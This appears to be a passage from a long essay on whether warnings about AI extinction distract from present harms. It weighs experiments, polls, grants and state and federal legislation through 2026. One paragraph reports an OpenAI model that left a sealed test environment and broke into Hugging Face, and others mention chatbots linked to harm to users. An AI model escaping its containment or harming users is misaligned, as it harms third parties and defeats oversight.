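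Surveys like these can show how informed opinion is spread. They are good evidence against the claims that only a few eccentrics take extinction seriously and that experts agree it is likely. They cannot show the true probability, because training neural networks doesn't teach anyone how governments behave in a crisis, and nobody has a record of forecasting extinctions correctly. Even on their own subject, AI researchers change their minds quickly. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the date by which they gave machines an even chance of doing every task better than people moved from 2060 to 2047. Estimates this unstable are a poor basis for deciding whether the risk of extinction is 5% or 10%.

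## Experiments on whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

If talk of extinction distracts people from present harms, people who have just read about extinction should worry less about bias, fraud or job losses than similar people who have not. Researchers can test this by randomly assigning what people read. They can't easily randomize budgets or legislation, so the experiments have measured opinions. Concern about present harms should fall if people have a fixed amount of attention and rise if alarm spreads to AI in general, the two possibilities Häggström raised.

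### Three experiments with news headlines

Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich, have run the most direct test. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people, none of whom took part twice. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered all three experiments, recording their predictions before they collected the data.

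One group of participants read five headlines, each with a few opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read about AI's present harms, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they all had the same tone.

Everyone then rated catastrophes, present harms and benefits. In the first experiment, participants rated how likely AI was to cause each outcome or be capable of causing it. Hoes and Gilardi later suspected that people answering this "capability" question were confusing how probable an outcome was with how bad it would be. In the second experiment, they therefore asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be if it happened. They used all three questions in the third experiment.

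The extinction headlines did make people more likely to believe that AI could cause a catastrophe, so participants had not simply ignored them. The headlines raised the capability rating by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third, about the same as if one reader in four had moved up a step.

The effects on ratings of present harms were less consistent:

| Experiment | Question about present harms | Scale | Effect of extinction headlines | Adjusted p-value |
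|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Capability | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Second | Likelihood | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Second | Impact | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Third | Capability | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Third | Capability | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Third | Likelihood | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Third | Impact | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A p-value is the probability of getting a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 predictions, so at the usual cut-off of 0.05, three or four would seem to succeed by luck even if the headlines had no effect. Adjusted p-values are higher to allow for the number of predictions tested.

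Only one of the seven results fits the distraction hypothesis. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower. The adjusted p-value of 0.051 just misses the cut-off, but it is hardly different from 0.049, so we shouldn't dismiss the result for that reason. The result is also plausible, because bias and misinformation may look smaller to someone who has just pictured the end of humanity. The editors of *Nature* and other critics of extinction warnings fear something like this.

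The third experiment repeated the question and found a slight rise instead. Its unadjusted p-value of 0.45 implies a margin of error of about 0.3 points. That rules out a fall as large as 0.42 among the Americans who took part, but not a fall of 0.1. Half the participants in the second experiment were British and none in the third were, so the effect could still be larger in Britain.

The evidence that talk of extinction makes people worry more about present harms is also weak. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, an essay on LessWrong, concludes from the charts that the extinction headlines clearly raised concern about present harms. But only the rise in the first experiment is convincing after adjustment, and it was measured with the question that Hoes and Gilardi later found ambiguous. It seems safest to conclude that five headlines about extinction have little effect,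 in either direction, on what people think about present harms.

The article's claim is weaker than its title suggests. Hoes and Gilardi write in the text that they did not find "consistent evidence" of distraction. Similarly, in the University of Zurich's announcement, Hoes said only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of attention to present problems.

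### Whether people worry more about present harms

In all four groups of the third experiment, participants thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than catastrophes, and more likely to do so. Hoes and Gilardi infer that people are much more concerned about present harms. The LessWrong essay objects that people can find extinction less likely without being less concerned about it. Someone who is sure that AI is already biased and gives extinction a 5% chance would rate bias as far more likely, but might still worry more about extinction.

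Participants also rated the impact of present harms and existential risks about the same, which is strange if they were imagining the end of humanity. Some may not have taken the question literally, and on a scale that stops at 10, they could not rate one outcome as thousands of times worse than another.

Another weakness of ratings as a test of distraction is that people can give every danger a 9, whereas ranking the dangers forces them to put one first. Hoes and Gilardi measured 19 outcomes over the three experiments, including rankings of the dangers, support for AI policies and willingness to sign a petition. In their article, they test the distraction hypothesis only on capability, likelihood and impact, although the rankings would be closer to what critics mean by distraction.

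### Which warnings make people act

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages about AI to find out which warnings campaigners could use to get people to sign a petition or contact their representative. Two of the four work for the Seismic Foundation, which tries to involve the public in AI risk, and the others work for the campaign agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. They believe the extinction risk is real and say early warnings about it moved them to act, but they suspect such warnings are the wrong way to recruit everyone else.

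An October 2025 survey tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages for each of six themes. Respondents answered 15 questions, each time choosing the most and least compelling messages from a different set of four. Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, while inequality, mental health and extinction did badly. Extinction came last overall, though people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth of the six.

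This method is useful for choosing a slogan, but it can't test the distraction hypothesis. Respondents had to choose one of four messages, so the themes competed by design, even for a respondent who found all of them alarming. The results also depend on which sentences were tested. Mental health scored badly largely because of one message, about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real, and three different sentences about extinction might have scored better too.

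Trippenbach and colleagues offer three explanations for the poor result. People avoid reminders of death, underestimate how quickly exponential growth adds up, and find it hard to care about dangers unlike anything they have experienced. The researchers acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that these tendencies explain reactions to AI. The last explanation has some indirect support. *If trying to communicate about AI risks make it vivid* describes an experiment with 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia, in which stories about AI risks raised concern more when they had an identifiable victim than when they gave statistics.

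Social Change Lab, a British group that studies social movements, had a similar result in March 2026. It had earlier sought funding for such experiments in Manifund's *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, hoping to learn how campaigners could turn concern into participation. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026), a forum post by a technology entrepreneur, reports that 3,467 British adults took part in the randomised trial. On an index of willingness to act, environmental harms scored 100, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and extinction 14. The top score is exactly 100, so the index probably rates each harm relative to the one that motivated people most. If so, a score of 14 doesn't mean that 14% of people would act.

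More than a quarter of the participants in the British trial signed a real petition for AI regulation. That is better evidence of motivation than a rating, but the figure covers the whole trial, so it doesn't show whether reading about extinction made people less willing to sign. In the forum post's example, about 300 people joined a London protest in February 2026 by PauseAI, the largest international group campaigning on extinction by AI, while a petition against a data centre in a small Pennsylvania town collected more than 1,800 signatures. The comparison is a little unfair, because people living near a data centre have an obvious personal stake and a project they can stop.

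If extinction is such a weak message, it is unlikely to distract the public from present harms. Campaigners who rely on it may mainly be wasting effort. Trippenbach and colleagues would rather start with the harms people already care about and use the public pressure to get laws that also help prevent catastrophe. Anger about teenagers who killed themselves after talking to chatbots, for example, could lead to compulsory safety testing, independent audits and protection for whistleblowers. This is a version of the preparation claim, and they admit the strategy could fail if legislators stop at age limits for chatbots.

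Voters may not need to fear extinction to support such laws. Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) reports on two rounds of message tests in the United States. Participants in the first round supported six AI policies whether or not they worried about a future catastrophe. When told that Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned of catastrophic risks, liberal participants found this fairly convincing, but conservative participants did not.

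### Public concern in 2026

Many Americans now believe AI could cause extinction, but few treat it as a political priority. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) presented a poll of 3,008 registered voters from late May and early June. In it, 27% thought humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues.

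Coxon's warning and others like it received wide news coverage in September. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported a poll that month in which about two-thirds of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. People can see a moderate risk of something they think is unlikely, so this doesn't mean that fear had more than doubled since Jain's poll. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and that they wanted to slow AI development without stopping it.

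Concern about more ordinary harms is also widespread. In February and March, the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that 41% of employed Americans were worried about losing their job or some of their hours because of AI. Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026) reports a Chapman University survey in which Americans feared AI's effects on politics and the economy more than climate change or running short of money. Travis M.'s *What's scaring people about AI?* compared 16 worries about AI and found that misinformation, scams and authoritarian control ranked well above the rest.

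Political differences give a rough check on the distraction hypothesis. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of American liberals concerned about this rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%. If fear of extinction reduced other worries, we might expect people on the left to be less worried about jobs. But in the Annenberg survey, 50% of employed Democrats were worried about losing work to AI, compared with 32% of Republicans. These are different surveys of overlapping groups, and a general distrust of AI companies could explain both patterns. Still, the results look more like general alarm about AI than like one worry displacing another.

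The warnings of September 2026 came close to repeating Hoes and Gilardi's experiment on whole countries. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* records growing worry in Britain that week, but general worry could rise even as concern about bias or fraud fell. To detect such a fall, pollsters would have had to ask the same detailed questions about present harms before and after the warnings, and compare the answers with those of people who had missed the news, though few such people were left by then.

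No one appears to have published a replication of Hoes and Gilardi's experiments since the September warnings. A new one would have the same difficulty, because most of the control group would already have read about extinction. Five more headlines would probably change people's minds less than in 2024, so a finding of no distraction would be weaker evidence that talk of extinction doesn't distract from present harms.

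### One sitting and a few headlines

Hoes and Gilardi measured opinions shortly after a single exposure, but critics of extinction warnings are usually concerned about years of coverage, whose effects might accumulate, or might fade as people get used to it. Brief messages often have small effects. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) describes an experiment in which the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang gave people forecasts that transformative AI would arrive at dates ranging from 2026 to 2060. The earlier dates made people only slightly more worried about their jobs and did not significantly change their views on government safety nets. If warning people that their jobs may soon be at risk has so little effect on their opinions about jobs, it's not surprising that headlines about extinction have little effect on their opinions about bias.

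Longer exposure to talk of extinction can have a larger effect. At the Harvard event on AI and extinction in March 2026, 89 people answered the same questions before and after about an hour of talks and discussion. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that their average estimate of the risk rose from about 50% to 57%. Of the 15 people who had known only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them, while none of the ten self-described experts raised theirs. However, there was no control group, and the questions didn't cover present harms. With a few questions about bias and job losses, this would have been a better test of distraction than another study using headlines.

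Conversely, a commenter on the LessWrong essay pointed out that concern about present harms might reduce concern about extinction and draw money and talented people away from alignment research. In Hoes and Gilardi's experiment, one group read about present harms and then rated existential risks, so their data could help test this, but the regressions in their article estimate the effects of the extinction headlines.

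### Why opinions cannot settle a claim about agendas

Participants in all these studies were members of the public. Hoes and Gilardi recruited theirs through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and balanced them by ideology and gender. Legislators, editors and the heads of charitable foundations have far more influence over which problems get attention, and they may react differently. A senator who reads about extinction, for example, also hears from staff, donors and party leaders about what to do next.

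More importantly, people can become more worried about one thing without becoming less worried about another, but a legislature's time is limited. Suppose a committee plans ten days of hearings on AI, all on discrimination and fraud. After a wave of warnings, its members become more worried about extinction, remain just as worried about discrimination and fraud, and give four of the ten days to extinction. Hoes and Gilardi's test would detect no distraction among the members, even though present harms now get six days of hearings instead of ten. But if the warnings persuade the committee to hold 20 days of hearings and it spends eight of them on extinction, present harms get 12 days, two more than originally planned.

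Conversely, even if the headlines had lowered concern about bias, legislators might have carried on as before because organised groups kept pressing them to act. Opinion polls and experiments are a better guide to policy on subjects that decide elections than on other subjects, and in June 2026 only 6% of voters named AI as one of their top two issues.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, therefore treats Hoes and Gilardi's findings as evidence against distraction in individual minds, but doesn't settle what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Arvind Narayanan drew the same distinction when he admitted that he had been wrong about the distraction argument. He had changed his mind more than a year before the article came out, and he didn't think the argument had proved right about politics either.

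Some critics now claim that AI companies avoid regulation by filling public debate with possible future risks. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) argues this and compares the companies with cigarette makers, who responded to evidence of harm in the 1950s by spreading doubt and calling for more research. Such a strategy could succeed even if the public remained just as worried about present harms, as long as it changed what legislators spent their time on or which laws they passed, so no experiment with headlines could test the claim.

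## The political record: have the two causes competed?

If talk of extinction displaces work on present harms, the loss should show in news coverage, foundation grants and legislation. But all three have grown since ChatGPT came out in November 2022. A charity that fights biased software may have more money than in 2021 but less than it would have if nobody had mentioned extinction. Counts of articles, grants and bills can therefore rule out a collapse in work on present harms, but not slower growth.

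### The critics' case

Ethan Mollick, a professor at Wharton, holds a moderate version of the distraction hypothesis. Mills (2026) interviewed him in November about his new book, *Co-Existence*, for *AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats*. Mollick fears that if the panic settles on extinction, nobody will be able to talk about anything else. He said people should obviously worry about the apocalypse, but he had "1,000 other things" on his mind that are already going to happen. He wants governments to encourage companies to use AI to help workers instead of replacing them, and he wants people to work out how a technology that is damaging schools could become a tutor for everyone.

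The science writer Philip Ball (2026) is angrier. In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, he lists fraud, child abuse images, copyright violations and political deepfakes as dangers that need urgent legislation. He cites science policy expert Jack Stilgoe's point that claims about extinction can create a smokescreen whether or not anyone intends it.

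Ball's best example is an OpenAI model that was supposed to stay in a sealed test environment but broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share data and models. News reports said the model had "gone rogue". The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell pointed out that OpenAI had turned off the safeguards that normally prevent hacking, and that its engineers had accidentally left the model a route to the internet. The description matters because legislators might respond to a rogue machine with alignment research or a ban, but to a careless company with security rules and liability. Both descriptions could be accurate, though, since a model that breaks into another company's systems when its safeguards are off is also a warning about more capable models.

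A few weeks later, Ball argued in Prospect (*We're all going to die, but not from AI*) that the AI industry had set the terms of the debate. In Ball's account, journalists assumed that the people who build the technology know best, and hardly anyone asked where their estimates came from. Other critics made similar arguments that autumn. Bode's *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'* (2026) accused the industry of talking the press into weeks of doomsday coverage, and Truthdig's *Discipline and Punish* (2026) said that the threat misdirects opposition as well as regulation. In *The Plausible Techno-Dystopian Future*, Grossman (2026) conceded that extinction deserves some attention but argued that fixating on it suits anyone who opposes the proven ways of dealing with disruptive technology.

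AlgorithmWatch takes long-term risks seriously but rejects AGI as the sole focus. Loi and colleagues accept that work on present harms and research on long-term safety could in theory help each other. They think this stops being possible once people multiply a small probability of extinction by countless future generations, because the result outweighs any present harm. They also suspect that such calculations favour dangers with short causal chains. For example, human rights violations could weaken democracies, which might then fail to cooperate against an existential threat, but few longtermists study this route. Loi and colleagues admit that showing such a bias would take empirical research.

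This is a fair criticism of strong longtermism, though it has less force against ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

### News, searches and grants

The first serious attempt to check the distraction hypothesis appeared in late 2023 on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people trying to work out how to do the most good. The author worked in AI governance and was closer to the safety side than to its critics.

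The analysis used Google searches to estimate whether interest in other AI topics fell when interest in extinction rose, after allowing for interest in AI generally. For most topics, the effect was too small to distinguish from zero. When searches about extinction rose by one standard deviation, searches about copyright fell by 0.3 standard deviations, while searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, rose by 0.3. These estimates assume that nothing else drove both kinds of search, an assumption the author admitted is probably wrong.

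The figures for grants are easier to interpret. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 for five years. In August 2023, three months after the one-sentence extinction statement, Ford gave the League $1.33 million for three years, almost four times as much per year. Ford's support for the Distributed AI Research Institute, another critic of the big AI companies, rose from about $330,000 a year to $550,000. In November 2023, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on present harms. Grants take months to arrange, so Ford may have made some of these decisions before the warnings of 2023 could influence them. But foundations remained interested afterwards. In October 2025 a group of ten foundations that included MacArthur and Omidyar committed $500 million over five years to giving ordinary people more say over AI.

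Loi and colleagues point to the funding on the other side, reporting that Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker with roots in effective altruism, has directed $336 million to AI safety research. That is a large sum for a small field, and it buys influence. But it is evidence that safety research displaced other work only if the funder would otherwise have spent the money on problems like bias. A donor who came to AI because of extinction might just as easily have paid for malaria nets.

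*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical review, finds the distraction argument largely unsupported. However, it relies heavily on the 2023 analysis, so it adds little independent support for that conclusion.

In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) used GPT-4o to identify the harms described in English-language articles about AI that national news outlets published between January 2022 and October 2024. Of the 16,312 articles from 27 countries that described any harm, 50.6% mentioned risks to society such as job losses and political deception, and 32.9% mentioned legal and rights problems such as bias and loss of privacy. Only 7.24% mentioned existential risks. Right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risks slightly more often than left-leaning ones.

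So coverage of extinction did not displace coverage of present harms in those years, even though the period includes the warnings of 2023. The measure is rough, because GPT-4o put about 15% of a checked sample into plainly wrong categories, and paywalls and dead links kept most of the articles out of the study. It also counts a front-page story the same as a short item that few people read. The study gives only one figure for the whole period, so it can't show whether coverage of bias fell in the months when coverage of extinction rose.

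Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024) do look at change over time in *Setting the AI Agenda*, though in a much smaller sample. They read 74 opinion pieces about AI from leading Swedish newspapers, the last from October 2023, and found more emphasis on short-term risks from 2022 onwards. The press may even emphasise present harms more than researchers do. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) found that misinformation, for example, ranked higher among the risks in news articles than in academic papers.

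None of these counts includes autumn 2026, when extinction dominated coverage of AI for weeks, so they can't refute Mollick. They are still good evidence against critics who made the same complaint in 2023.

### What state legislatures passed

In the United States, most new AI laws come from the states. The counts below differ mainly because they include different things. MultiState's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation* counts almost anything related to AI, including study committees and budget items. Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (2025) counts only bills likely to put direct duties on companies, and its figure for laws includes bills that were waiting for a governor's signature. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026) gives figures from a New York University research centre that counts laws about data centres separately.

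| Count | Period | Bills introduced | Laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiState | 2024 | 635 | 99 |
| MultiState | 2025 | 1,208 | 145 |
| Future of Privacy Forum | 2025 | 210 | 20 |
| Brennen | 2025 | not given | 159 |
| Brennen | 2026, to July 1 | not given | 109 |

Very few of these laws concern catastrophe. Of the 20 that the Future of Privacy Forum counted, two cover frontier models, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. By July 2026, states had passed 14 laws that year on companion chatbots, which simulate a friend or partner, and at least six on health insurers' use of AI. Only Illinois was about to add a full frontier-model law. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) counted three states with such laws in October. The number of laws understates the attention frontier models received, because one hard-fought bill can take more of a legislature's time than a dozen easy ones.

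Legal protection against algorithmic discrimination did collapse, which is the sort of loss that critics of extinction talk fear most. Colorado passed a broad law against such discrimination in 2024, then greatly narrowed it in 2026 after years of argument, and Brennen describes a "near total collapse" of such laws across the country.

The timing doesn't suggest that extinction talk caused the change. In 2025, well before the alarm of autumn 2026, no state passed a law as broad as Colorado's. Legislators who gave up on discrimination laws turned to other present harms, some of which appealed to both parties, and regulated chatbots and insurers. Brennen thinks pressure from the federal government helped shape the change. Not everyone has given up. Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) reports that New York's Senate passed a Colorado-style bill and sent it to the Assembly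 in June. Engine also describes a single Connecticut law with rules for frontier developers, chatbots and young users.

Mollick's complaint about jobs and schools has some support here, since neither is among the eight trends Brennen describes. But these laws came before the September warnings, so the neglect must have some other cause as well.

### The 2023 statement and the Bletchley summit

The extinction statement of May 2023 divided the two causes, but the main American policy that followed served both. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as the dangers of the most powerful models. Joy Buolamwini, founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, had warned that talk of hypothetical harms diverts money and legislators' attention, but she called the order "quite comprehensive". Senate majority leader Chuck Schumer held nine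 forums on AI that autumn and winter. One was about alignment and doomsday scenarios, while others covered work, elections, privacy and copyright.

Loi and colleagues see those forums as an example of effective altruists' influence, because Open Philanthropy had paid for a fellow in the office of Martin Heinrich, one of the four senators who led the process. The fellowship shows that the funder had access to the Senate, but the list of topics suggests that this access did not keep present harms off the agenda.

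Present harms got less attention than existential risk at the summit the British government held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Three of the four round tables on risk covered subjects related to existential risk, and the other covered democracy, rights and fairness. The government argued that existing national and international bodies could deal with present harms. More than 100 trade unions and civil society groups protested in an open letter that the summit had shut out the workers and communities AI affects most. The two causes clearly competed here, because a two-day meeting can hold only a limited number of sessions.

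However, the summit also gave the other side a chance to make its case, which a count of the summit's sessions would miss. Kamala Harris, then the US vice-president, used her trip to London to argue that a faulty algorithm that cancels an old man's health cover is existential for him. She also announced the foundations' $200 million there.

Both causes then lost ground. Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office in January 2025, which removed its parts on bias and on dangerous models. A month later Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said the institute would not focus on bias. The institute kept its work on extreme risks, which fits the distraction hypothesis, but it also set up a team on criminal uses of AI such as fraud and child abuse images. Bias lost out partly to other present harms, as in the American states.

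### The fight over state laws

Pre-emption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject, has united the two causes more than any other issue. In 2025 Republican senators proposed a multi-year ban on state regulation of AI. Child safety campaigners, musicians, state attorneys general and AI safety groups objected, and the Senate rejected it 99 to 1. These groups did not need to agree about extinction, because both frontier-model laws and consumer protection depended on the states.

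Trump tried again in December 2025 with an executive order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and told officials to look into withholding broadband money from states with "onerous" laws. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported in June that states were still legislating. But by July only 29 states had passed AI laws that year, compared with 39 by the same date in 2025. States passed many new laws on child safety and data centres, which the order had listed among the subjects that federal law should leave to them.

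In June 2026 a Republican and a Democrat in the House proposed a compromise. According to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), their draft would freeze state laws on AI development for three years and require audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year. Tech Times reports that labour unions and consumer advocates opposed it. A safety group also objected because it thought the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Groups from both causes were unwilling to give up state laws for a federal bill they considered weak.

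*White House offers to trade state AI preemption for federal online safety* (Stan, 2026) describes negotiations in which the administration would accept laws on children's online safety, digital copies of people's voices and faces, and age checks if Congress blocked state AI laws. That deal could have eliminated the states' frontier-model laws in exchange for protection against present harms, the reverse of what the distraction hypothesis predicts.

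### Autumn 2026

In July 2026 the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, signed by more than 1,100 employees of AI companies, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. In September Jacob Coxon resigned and warned about extinction. Dario Amodei of Anthropic then called for a slowdown, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported him.

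The argument was harsher this time than in the fight over pre-emption. Ball and others attacked the warnings as a distraction, although Ball accepted that Coxon and his former colleague Evan Hubinger were sincere. Some people who care about inequality and workers had already been ignoring advanced AI. Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI*, written before the September warnings, describes left-wing magazines and academics who treat chatbots as little more than autocomplete. If the technology is a fraud, legislators have no reason to prepare for it. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI called this dismissal a generational mistake, because whoever takes up a big problem first sets the rules for debating it.

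Advocates of workers' rights may therefore have less influence over laws on advanced AI partly because so many of them stayed out of the debate. The best-known exception is Senator Bernie Sanders, a longtime campaigner for workers who was behind September's bill to ban superintelligence.

The effect on Congress was quick but inconclusive. *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (McDaniel, 2026) found lawmakers more willing to regulate AI development but no quick path to a law. Within a week of Coxon's warning, Senate negotiators were discussing a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

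A bill like that could prove the critics right. Fear of extinction would give senators a reason to pass it, and the states might lose their rules on chatbots or insurers in exchange. Much would depend on which state laws it overrode, and on whether a duty of care let injured patients sue or applied only to catastrophes.

The state laws survive for now. On December 1, Craig Jones (2026) wrote in *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year* that CCIA, a technology trade association, expected more state legislation in 2027 and still wanted a consistent national approach. He added that California had enacted several laws on chatbots and digital replicas. California had passed no AI laws in 2026 by July 1, so these laws were signed or took effect while the alarm was growing. This is only a weak test of whether the alarm distracted legislators, because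 California's legislature finishes its work at the end of August and had voted before Coxon resigned.

In November Amodei proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. His plan includes compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies, and government power to block risky training. A developer might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The plan is for frontier labs, so it would do little for someone whom a landlord's screening software wrongly rejected. But it wouldn't prevent Congress from helping that person, unless a final bill combined it with broad pre-emption.

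Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on November 9. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk, The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The alerts could help with present harms as well as catastrophic ones. But the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, and a promise this weak is unlikely to have displaced any other work.

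### Do the warnings serve the companies?

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to *AI leaders beg* (Axios, 2026). He had accused Anthropic of the same thing a year earlier. Regulatory capture means companies shape the rules meant to restrain them, in this case so that only a few large developers could afford to comply. Critics on the left often suspect the companies too, but they want stricter rules, whereas Sacks wants fewer.

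Alexander replies that the theories about the companies' motives are clearly false, because many of the people giving the warnings do not profit from them. Yoshua Bengio, who shared computing's highest prize with Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, had never worked for a major AI company when he began campaigning in 2023. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he risked about $2 million in shares by refusing to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. LeCun, by contrast, is not worried and runs an AI company worth $3 billion.

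Alexander's other evidence is when Amodei and Altman spoke about AI safety. Amodei took part in a long discussion about the dangers of superintelligence in October 2013, when neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed and he did not work in technology. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he said on a podcast that he hoped AI developers could learn to cooperate on safety. In February 2015, ten months before OpenAI announced its founding, Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was a threat to humanity's existence.

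This is convincing evidence that the leaders did not invent the worry to sell a product. It is less useful for explaining why they now support one law and oppose another, because a person can sincerely fear extinction for years and still prefer the safety rules that cost their own company least.

The companies' lobbying is better evidence on that point, and it is mixed. *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Time, 2023) reports that in 2022 OpenAI told European officials the EU's AI Act should not automatically treat general-purpose systems like its own as high-risk. Altman signed the extinction statement in May 2023. As critics suspect, a company was warning the public about the distant future after quietly asking for lighter rules on products it was already selling.

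But AI companies have also fought laws meant to prevent catastrophe. In 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed California's SB 1047, which would have required safety measures against catastrophic harm from the largest models, and the governor vetoed it. Anthropic asked for changes to that bill and endorsed its milder successor, SB 53, in 2025. OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047 is evidence against the claim that it was using fear of extinction to win strict safety laws that would crush its rivals.

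The distraction and capture theories are also hard to reconcile, because companies talk about extinction to avoid regulation in the first and to be regulated in the second. A company could have both motives only if the new law were tolerable and overrode worse ones, which is why pre-emption matters so much.

The warnings could benefit large companies even if everyone giving them sincerely fears extinction. Suppose that outside testing and paperwork cost every developer $10 million a year. A company with revenue of $20 billion would spend 0.05% of it on the requirements, while a start-up with revenue of $20 million would spend half. The rule would therefore protect the large company from competition.

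Legislators can reduce this effect. California's frontier-model law, for example, puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Some of Amodei's proposals would also hurt the leaders most. A 60-to-90-day wait before a much stronger model can help build its successor would slow the developer with the strongest model and give competitors time to catch up.

Overriding state laws would be a different kind of benefit, sparing every developer the cost of following dozens of different rules. The largest companies, which operate in every state, would save the most. Someone who wants to know whether a safety bill serves the industry should therefore look at which state protections it would remove, and what it would replace them with, before guessing whether its supporters are sincere.

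## How regulation changed earlier technologies: statistical studies

The state laws that Congress might override protect people from harm today. According to the steering claim, laws like these also change the kinds of technology that companies build. AI laws are too new for there to be many statistics on their effects, but economists have studied the question for cars, chemicals, medical devices and phone apps, usually by counting patents before and after a rule changed.

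A fall in patents can mean several things. If a country taxes petrol heavily and its carmakers then file fewer engine patents, they may be inventing less, they may have moved the same engineers to batteries, or they may have moved the engine laboratory abroad. People who complain that regulation kills innovation often treat all three as the same loss. The steering claim is most interesting if the engineers have switched to batteries.

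A government can redirect invention in at least four ways:

- make one design more expensive than another
- set a target that no current product meets
- open a market or close one
- become a customer itself.

### Lawsuits over jaw implants

In 1990 Vitek, the leading American maker of artificial jaw joints, went bankrupt after widespread problems with such implants. Many patients then sued DuPont, the much richer chemical company that had supplied Vitek's polymers. Suppliers of silicone faced similar lawsuits over breast implants. These suppliers sold the same materials to many industries and earned little from implants, so a growing number of them stopped selling to implant makers. This also hurt makers of heart valves and other devices not involved in the lawsuits.

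Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation*, used this episode to study how a sudden rise in legal risk affects invention. They collected all US medical device patents that inventors applied for between 1985 and 1995 and later received. They then used a program to identify, from the patents' descriptions, which types of technology involved implants.

Galasso and Luo compared patents on implants with patents on other medical devices before and after 1990, because a recession, for example, might have reduced research on every kind of device. They found 36% fewer implant patents after 1990 than there would have been if implants had kept pace with other devices. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose implant patents fell from 100 a year to 80 while patents on other devices rose from 100 to 125. Implant patents would also have reached 125 if they had kept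 pace, so the shortfall is 45 out of 125, or 36%, although implant patents fell by only 20%.

Economists call this method difference-in-differences. It works only if the two groups would have followed similar trends without the lawsuits. Nobody can observe that, but implants and other devices had followed similar trends before 1990. A gap opened that year and widened as more suppliers left.

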